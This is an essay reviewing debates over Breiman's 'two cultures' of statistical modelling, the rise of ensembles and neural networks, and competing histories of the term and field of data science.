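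Jones's label of instrumentalism suits Vapnik, who used the word himself, better than it suits Breiman. Breiman asked which variables matter in hepatitis, which he would have had no reason to do if he cared only about successful prediction. He held that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. Cutler believes Breiman never seriously produced a practical version of boosting, a rival way of combining trees, because he wanted meaningful results for data analysis, not only predictions. Breiman used prediction to test whether a model had captured something about nature, which is close to what many scientific realists would recommend.

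### The statisticians answer

The journal printed four replies with Breiman's paper. David Cox, whose own model for survival times was a standard tool in medicine, disagreed with its main argument. He accepted that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts under stable conditions, such as flood warnings. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Held-out records can't test that prediction, because they all reflect the present rate of X-ray use. Cox wanted a model to connect with background knowledge, suggest a process that could have generated the data, and contain quantities with a clear meaning in the subject. He saw fit as broadly related to predictive success, but "not the primary basis for model choice". He also suspected that poor data and badly designed studies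 limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does.

Breiman conceded the point about X-rays. He thought it reasonable to build a model from scientific knowledge when data are too scarce for prediction but somebody must still set a policy. He did not accept this as the normal case, however. Geneticists were measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, and he thought it untenable to start with a formal model there. He also rejected Cox's complaint that he had caricatured mainstream statistics. Cox had described careful work, but Breiman estimated that people who ran standard models from software packages outnumbered statisticians who worked that way by at least 100 to 1.

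Efron thought Breiman had overstated both the role of prediction and the profession's lack of interest in it. He wrote that the prediction culture around Stanford was much bigger than 2%, and that ordinary inference already involves prediction: a trial of two drugs on 20 patients is meant to predict which would work better in everyone else. The post office needs only correct readings of handwritten addresses, but the ultimate aim of most statistical surveys is to find causes. Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. Breiman replied that if a model is barely more accurate than guessing, its conclusions about causes deserve little trust. That is a good reason to measure accuracy, but an accurate model can still be wrong about causes.

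Emanuel Parzen welcomed the criticism of current practice but counted many more than two cultures, including Bayesian statisticians, specialists in robust methods and his own school, which worked with quantiles. Breiman kept his division because it rested on one clear question, whether the analyst is modelling the inside of the box.

Bruce Hoadley supported Breiman from his experience in business at Fair, Isaac, where engineers had been predicting since the 1960s which borrowers would fall behind. In a simplified version of their method, they turned a year of monthly bills and payments (24 numbers) into about 10,000 features. They claimed only that the resulting formula worked on a test sample, not that it was true. This history complicates Jones's genealogy because the engineers were responding to what lenders needed, and Hoadley mentions no military sponsor.

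Hoadley's best example also blurs Breiman's distinction between the two cultures. He used logistic regression, which had lost the hepatitis comparison, to build a credit score with 162 weights, only one of which was statistically significant. Standard textbook practice would have been to remove most of them, but he kept them. His "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a slimmer scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later. A data modeller would use the same equation, so whether it counts as a data model depends on what the analyst claims for it. *Bridging Breiman’s Brook*, a reassessment from 2021, has a section on merging the two kinds of modelling.

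Hoadley insisted that his company's models were readable as well as accurate, because clients demanded it and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve the models. Breiman considered this an exception. He told of a money manager who picked stocks with neural networks and showed clients simple trees fitted to the networks' outputs: "Keeps them happy!" The story is a poor answer to Hoadley, because the trees only approximate the networks. A client who asks why the fund bought a particular share may get a reason that had nothing to do with the purchase.

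### What to do next

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, was unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he recalls first thinking that Breiman was trying to separate models that merely describe data from causal models of how the data arise. Breiman's distinction is different, because an ordinary regression is a data model in his sense even if it doesn't show what would happen if somebody intervened.

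Wiggins learned from biologists and from the Times that people usually want to know what to do. In High Signal, he describes a doctor who gives expensive drugs to rich patients and cheaper ones to everybody else. Suppose the rich recover more often because they were already healthier. A random forest could predict recovery well from the choice of drug, and shuffling that variable could make the drug look important even if it did nothing. Testing the forest on held-out patients would not reveal the error, because the same doctor chose their drugs in the same way.

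The randomised experiments that Wiggins favours would expose the error. A software company can run them cheaply and gradually shift towards whatever works, while still occasionally trying the alternatives. It doesn't need a theory of why a discount keeps a subscriber, so his caveat does little to support the data-modelling culture. Cox's objection applies where nobody can run the experiment. No one will assign a random half of the population to extra X-rays, so an estimate of their effect has to rest partly on assumptions about the process that produced the data.

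### Did forests prepare the way for neural networks?

Jones ends his history of methods by arguing that the comeback neural networks began to make in about 2012 "rests squarely" on practitioners' acceptance of opaque models. A generation earlier, he writes, people had found neural networks deeply problematic because they were inscrutable. Then ensembles such as random forests, which combine many models, predicted so well that practitioners came to accept their opacity. In *Decision Trees, Random Forests, and the Genealogy of the Black Box* (2023), he likewise makes trees central to the shift from intelligibility to prediction.

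His evidence in the article is thin. He cites Breiman's remark that a combined model is almost inscrutable but can be quite accurate, and the victory of a large ensemble in the 2009 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Both show that some people accepted opaque ensembles, but not that this acceptance changed anyone's mind about neural networks.

The paper that set off the revival partly supports him. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It cites Breiman's random forests and lessons from the Netflix Prize for the point that combining models reduces errors. The researchers also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, as a substitute for averaging many networks that requires less computation. In the 2012 ImageNet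 competition, their entry averaged seven networks and failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures. The runner-up, also an ensemble, missed 26.2%. But a single network missed only 18.2%, so most of the lead did not come from averaging.

A prologue to the paper's later reprint is more direct evidence against Jones. It describes how the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The acceptance of ensembles had evidently not made opaque models respectable in computer vision. The reprint attributes the revival of neural networks mainly to greater computing power and a much larger set of labelled pictures.

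The order of events is also a problem for Jones. By his own account, pattern recognition researchers were already using neural networks merely as tools for prediction in the 1960s. When Breiman presented bagging at the main neural-network conference in 1994, Cutler reports, the audience embraced it immediately. These researchers had accepted black boxes before random forests existed. Ensembles gave them useful techniques and may have made opaque models easier to defend elsewhere, but "rests squarely" is too strong. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two of the 2012 result. Breiman had gone to his first neural-network conference in 1992 as a grim sceptic and was converted by the same kind of evidence, lower error rates on test data than he had ever seen.

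## Statistics, computer science and the dispute over origins

By the late 1980s, companies, laboratories and intelligence agencies had stored far more data than they could analyse. Usama Fayyad, a computer scientist, wrote in 1998 that a large data store was still close to being a "write-only, data tomb". Data mining began in the early 1990s as an attempt to get something useful out of these stores. According to Jones, data miners took their tools from pattern recognition, from other branches of artificial intelligence and from applied statistics, including the work of Tukey and Breiman.

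They had to adapt the tools, because most existing algorithms were designed for data that fit in a computer's memory. Jones has written separately about Apriori, a method that avoids this problem. Suppose a supermarket with 10,000 products wants to know which pairs customers often buy together. There are almost 50 million possible pairs, but a pair can't be common unless both products are. The program reads the receipts once to count single products and keeps, say, the 500 that sell often enough. It then reads the receipts again and counts only the 124,750 pairs among those 500.

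Running this program requires no hypothesis about shoppers, which is partly why statisticians disliked it. Economists had long used "data mining" as an insult for what Grus calls hacking a p-value, and Alvarado cites Michael Lovell's 1983 warning against the practice.

Held-out data can catch many of the false discoveries that result, but statisticians also cared about where the data came from. They preferred to plan a survey or experiment around a question, whereas data miners started with records that a till or booking system had produced for another purpose and looked for questions they might answer with them. Alvarado quotes an early paper in the field, "American Airlines is looking for patterns in its frequent flyer databases," and remarks that no data analyst would say this in public.

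### The core of statistics

In May 2002, about 50 people met at the request of the US National Science Foundation to discuss the future of statistics. Lindsay, Kettenring and Siegmund (2004) summarised the results in *A Report on the Future of Statistics*. One complaint was about funding. By the foundation's count, American universities awarded 822 doctorates in statistics in 2000 and 925 in the rest of mathematics. A mathematicians' survey counted only 310 in statistics and 809 in the rest of mathematics, but even by that count statistics accounted for more than a quarter of the total. Yet only three of the 22 program directors in the foundation's mathematics division handled statistics and probability.

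The division's leaders answered that the number of directors depended on the number of grant applications, and that by this measure statistics already had more than its share. Statisticians were applying elsewhere, especially to the National Institutes of Health, and had therefore lost influence in the division that paid for almost all research on statistics itself.

Lindsay and colleagues called this research the core of the field and defined it as work "focused inward, on the subject itself". They feared that statisticians were so busy helping other scientists that too few would remain to turn scattered methods into general ones. Their main example was the false discovery rate. A scientist who tests 1,000 places for a signal at the 5% level can expect about 50 false alarms if there is nothing to find. Medical statisticians had struggled with this problem for years. Theorists then justified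 a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. In 2001, astrophysicists set the limit at a quarter and flagged eight ripples in the distribution of matter in the universe, while rival groups were still working through their data.

In a printed reply, Breiman said the definition of the core "denigrates the way that the most important advances in statistics have occurred". Like Cleveland, he thought these advances came from people working on real data, as when least squares arose in astronomy and correlation in the study of heredity. He called the report a step into the past. The false discovery rate supports Breiman on where the problem came from, since the problem arose in medicine, but supports Lindsay and colleagues on how a solution spreads. Lindsay and colleagues also found that 348 of 500 recent citations of Efron's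 bootstrap paper came from outside statistics.

David Madigan and Werner Stuetzle gave a different answer: "statistics is an engineering discipline and methodology is its core". They meant that the job of statisticians is to build tools for analysing data, and that computer science matters as much to this work as mathematics does. They looked at doctoral programmes at 12 major universities and found that almost all had core courses in estimation, testing and probability, but most gave students no practice with text, relational databases, the design of algorithms or prediction beyond the classical linear model. Students' computing skills, they wrote, were "often woeful". Jones quotes their sentence about engineering only as far as "methodology", which omits their claim that methodology is the core of statistics.

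Jones also makes the quarrel look wider than it was. He quotes Breiman's attack but doesn't mention that Lindsay and colleagues had cited Breiman's 2001 paper with approval. They wanted to bring machine learning into the core of statistics, and thought computing was becoming at least as important to statisticians as probability theory. They disagreed with Breiman mainly about whether inward-looking research deserved more money. The profession later moved towards Breiman's position. The American Statistical Association's *‘Statistics at a Crossroads’ Recommendations Are Released* (2021) lists the proposals of another report the foundation sponsored. The first is to put practice at the centre of statistics, supported by theory and computation.

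### Who owns data science?

By 2012 the job title "data scientist" had spread well beyond Facebook and LinkedIn, and statisticians noticed that people were discussing data science without them. In 2013 Marie Davidian, president of the American Statistical Association, wrote a column asking whether statisticians weren't already data scientists. Davidian had looked up the founding members of a new National Consortium for Data Science in North Carolina. The members included Davidian's own university, but none of their 17 representatives was a statistician.

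In 2014 Bin Yu, president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, told colleagues to "own data science". Yu divided the field into statistics, computing, knowledge of the subject being studied, teamwork and communication, and found each of these in an earlier statistician. One was Herman Hollerith, who invented a punched-card system for the 1890 US census. Alvarado objects that claiming Hollerith as a predecessor would not have helped anyone get a job at Facebook in 2008. Yu had good evidence that statisticians had done such work in the past, but employers wanted to know whether new graduates could do it.

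Davidian also signed a more modest statement with her predecessor and successor as president. They conceded that data science went "far beyond our traditional activities" and urged statisticians to become valued members of teams that others might lead.

Myers (2014), in *Future of Statistical Science Remains Healthy*, summarised a workshop report that found robust growth in statistics enrolment and plenty of new problems to work on. But statisticians were upset because other people were getting the credit and the leadership, as one would expect from Wiggins and Jones's account.

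### Michigan's $100 million

In September 2015 the University of Michigan announced it would spend $100 million over five years on data science. Campus Technology's *U Michigan Will Spend $100 Million on New Data Science Initiative* (2015) lists 35 new faculty members, more computing capacity and a Michigan Institute for Data Science, or MIDAS. The statistician Jeff Wu had proposed renaming statistics "data science" eighteen years earlier, in an inaugural lecture at the same university.

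Donoho described how the announcement would look to a statistician. Michigan had a large and respected statistics department, but the initiative's leaders came from electrical engineering and computer science and from the medical school. The opening symposium had more than 20 speakers, one of whom came from the statistics department. Yet much of the work the university promised sounded like ordinary applied statistics.

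Three readers at Michigan objected. Al Hero, one of the initiative's leaders, told Donoho that statisticians had helped plan it, that the symposium speakers all relied on statistical methods, and that more than 30 of its 135 affiliated faculty were statisticians. Donoho accepted all this and said he had no criticism of the programme itself, but argued that the university had hidden the role of statistics to make data science look new.

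Hero's figures show that Michigan did not exclude statisticians, but they don't show who was in charge. In 2019, MIDAS announced that its new director would be H.V. Jagadish, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, which favours Donoho's account. Donoho's view that commerce shaped these programmes also has some support, as Xconomy's *U-M Announces $100 Million Data Science Initiative* reports plans to work with the car, chemical, finance and drug industries, among others.

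Michigan has since renamed the institute the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society because, according to MIDAS (2026), the university had recognised AI as central to the institute's mission. In June, MIDAS (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud-computing business would give the institute's researchers access to AI technology and training. Government Technology reports on a smaller institute for AI and data science at Wayne State University in Detroit, with a planned cost of $200,000 over three years. At both universities, data science now shares an institute with AI.

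Data science degrees have spread despite limited agreement on what they should contain. In 2024, Alvarado counted hundreds of master's programmes in data science and related fields, and a handful of doctoral programmes and whole schools, but found little consensus on a definition. In 2015, Donoho examined one of the early master's degrees, at Berkeley. Only one of its five foundation courses, on storing and retrieving data, was clearly outside what a statistics department might teach. Yet the university's information school ran the degree, and few of the teachers seemed to be statisticians by training. Donoho thought the new degrees might be undoing the work of Hotelling, who had helped bring about statistics departments by complaining in 1940 that people without mathematical training were teaching statistics.

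### Following the name

Alvarado, who works at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, starts his history from the term "data science". The Air Force's Data Sciences Laboratory, which ran from 1963 to 1972, dealt with "astronomical amounts" of data. Much of it was pictures or speech, most of it contained errors and noise, and some lost its value unless a computer processed it immediately. In 1974 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur proposed "data science" as a new name for computer science. He defined it as the science of dealing with data once it has been established, and left the relation between data and the world to other fields.

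Two Japanese statisticians gave the phrase almost the opposite meaning. Ohsumi used it in the early 1990s for organising the flood of datasets, software and reports that research institutes were producing. Chikio Hayashi was asked what it meant when he used it at a conference in Paris in 1993. At the next conference, in 1996, he answered that data science covers the design, collection and analysis of data. Hayashi thought mathematical statisticians had lost touch with reality and data analysts had become too willing to accept whatever data they were given. Ohsumi similarly rejected data mining because it ignored how people had acquired the data.

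Wu had proposed the new name even earlier, in a 1985 lecture in China, partly because the Chinese word for statistics suggested the routine work of government bureaus. In 1997 Jon Kettenring, who later co-wrote the National Science Foundation report, told the American Statistical Association that statistics was "the data science of the 21st century". He added that the field might need professional help with its image. Alvarado treats all this, along with Cleveland's 2001 plan, as a failed attempt at rebranding.

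He is right that the attempt failed in industry, where Facebook and LinkedIn took up the title without consulting statisticians. But he also says that universities have recently moved the meaning of data science towards an expanded statistics. If so, the statisticians have had some success. "Rebranding" also understates the aims of Hayashi, who wanted to change how researchers collect data, and Cleveland, who wanted to change what departments spend money on.

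Alvarado has weak evidence for his larger claim that the name has a continuous history and that nobody invented it afresh. He thinks Hammerbacher probably picked up "data scientist" from working scientists, because Hammerbacher compared his team's work to that of physics graduate students and hired someone from a bioinformatics laboratory. That shows Hammerbacher saw a resemblance between his team's work and science, but not where he got the term. Because Cleveland wrote about what "the field of data science" has historically done, Alvarado also infers that Cleveland knew the older usage. But Cleveland's example is progress in Bayesian statistics, so he was more likely applying his new name to his own field's past. "Data" and "science" are common words, and several people could easily have combined them independently.

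Donoho traces the history of a practice, learning from data, and mentions Naur only in a footnote, as someone who used the phrase "data science" in a different sense. The links in his line of descent are better documented. Cleveland co-edited Tukey's collected works, and Tukey taught Donoho at Princeton. But Donoho's account makes the reformers look more united than they were. He counts both Cleveland and Breiman among his heroes, but, as Alvarado points out, Cleveland thought data mining had been of limited benefit to analysts, while Breiman urged statisticians to learn from the people doing that kind of work. Donoho also leaves out the Air Force laboratory and its work on pattern recognition.

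Jones's article lies between the two. Like Alvarado, he gives military laboratories a large role and looks beyond the United States. He describes Jean-Paul Benzécri, who founded a French school of computer-based data analysis and predicted that its progress would upset "all of statistics". He also quotes Hayashi's description of mathematical statistics as "good-for-nothing and not understandable". According to Ohsumi, the phrase "data science" first came up in 1992 at a meeting of French and Japanese data analysts in Montpellier. These movements show that unhappiness with mathematical statistics was international. They fit less well into a history of prediction, because Benzécri's school focused on exploring and describing data, and Hayashi wanted to understand the phenomena behind the data.

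### Statistics or engineering?

Donoho thinks the skills that supposedly set data scientists apart are mostly ways of coping with machines that are awkward to use. His example is finding the largest number in a column of data. In R this takes six characters, max(x). If the data are spread over 1,000 computers, getting the same result takes much more work, because each computer must find its own largest number and another program must then find the largest of those.

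The method doesn't carry over to every calculation. Suppose three computers hold the numbers 1, 2, 9; 3, 4, 5; and 6, 7, 8. Their medians are 2, 4 and 7, and the median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. Donoho himself complains that spreading data across many computers pushes analysts towards cruder methods. The engineering therefore affects which questions people can answer, which is a good reason to count it as part of the analysis. Sean Owen, a data science director at Cloudera, objected that Donoho's history left out data engineering, which Owen considered most of data science. Donoho replied that particular tools soon become obsolete. Hadoop, his example, had already given way to Spark, which made the same job much easier.

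In a message to Donoho in October 2015, Wiggins called data science a form of engineering and predicted that "the doers in this field will define it". He was speaking for himself, and the book he later wrote with Jones does not choose a definition. Calling data science engineering may not separate it sharply from statistics, because Madigan and Stuetzle had already called statistics an engineering discipline.

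Alvarado says that as degrees drifted towards statistics, many graduates couldn't do the work companies wanted, so companies created a separate job, the data engineer. This suggests that Donoho underrated the demand for engineering, but also that employers came to see engineering as a separate job from data science, as Donoho had. However, Alvarado is generalising from his own experience and gives no figures on graduates or jobs.

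### Contests, money and too much data

Donoho thinks Breiman missed the main reason for the success of prediction, which Donoho calls the common task framework, a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Under this framework, organisers publish examples with the right answers, such as recordings with transcripts. Competitors use the examples to build prediction rules and send the rules to a referee, who tests them on data the competitors have never seen and reports the scores.

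This is a stricter use of held-out data than Breiman's own comparisons, and it meets Efron's worry about unfair comparisons because competitors can't choose the test and each method has somebody who wants it to win. Small gains also add up. Liberman found that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor. At 10% a year, an error rate of 20% would fall to about 7% in a decade.

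Donoho's best example is machine translation. In the 1960s John Pierce, a colleague of Tukey's at Bell Labs, reviewed the field for the US government and concluded that its poor results were obscured by impressive theories. American funding for the field almost disappeared. By the late 1980s, an IBM team was making progress with Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then began running contests, and a government standards institute kept the test data and did the scoring.

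The 2012 ImageNet competition, which persuaded computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks, also fits Donoho's account. But contests can't explain how the preference for prediction began, because the engineers at Philco and at Fair, Isaac already had it in the 1960s, without any public contest. A good score also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the method. Netflix never used the winning entry from its $1 million contest.

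Jones puts more weight on funding from military and intelligence agencies, which didn't insist on causal models. The National Security Agency also organised early conferences on databases. This helps explain why so much of the work took place outside statistics departments, though demand from lenders led to the same kind of work at Fair, Isaac. Jones's explanation complements Donoho's. Pierce had ended funding for machine translation because he couldn't see real progress behind the theories. A contest gave officials a reason to keep paying, because they could see the error rate fall from year to year.

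Alvarado's explanation is "data impedance", his name for the gap between the data people collect and their ability to process them. In 1967 a NASA publication estimated that one satellite might send back more than 100 billion words of data, the equivalent of several hundred thousand books. The gap was real, but Alvarado says it has persisted since the 1960s, so it can't easily explain why prediction became so much more prominent after 1990. A surplus of data also doesn't force anyone to prefer prediction. Donoho points out that statisticians have long dealt with large datasets by sampling. If a telephone company has 100 million customers and their bills have a standard deviation of $50, a random sample of 10,000 gives the average bill with a standard error of $50 / √10,000 = $0.50.

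Jones ends his article by describing a change of purpose, in which data scientists moved from the aggregates of mathematical statistics to particular people, diseases and films. A sample is much less useful for this purpose. A company that wants to guess which film each customer will like next needs records for all its customers and a prediction for each one, whether or not it can explain their tastes.
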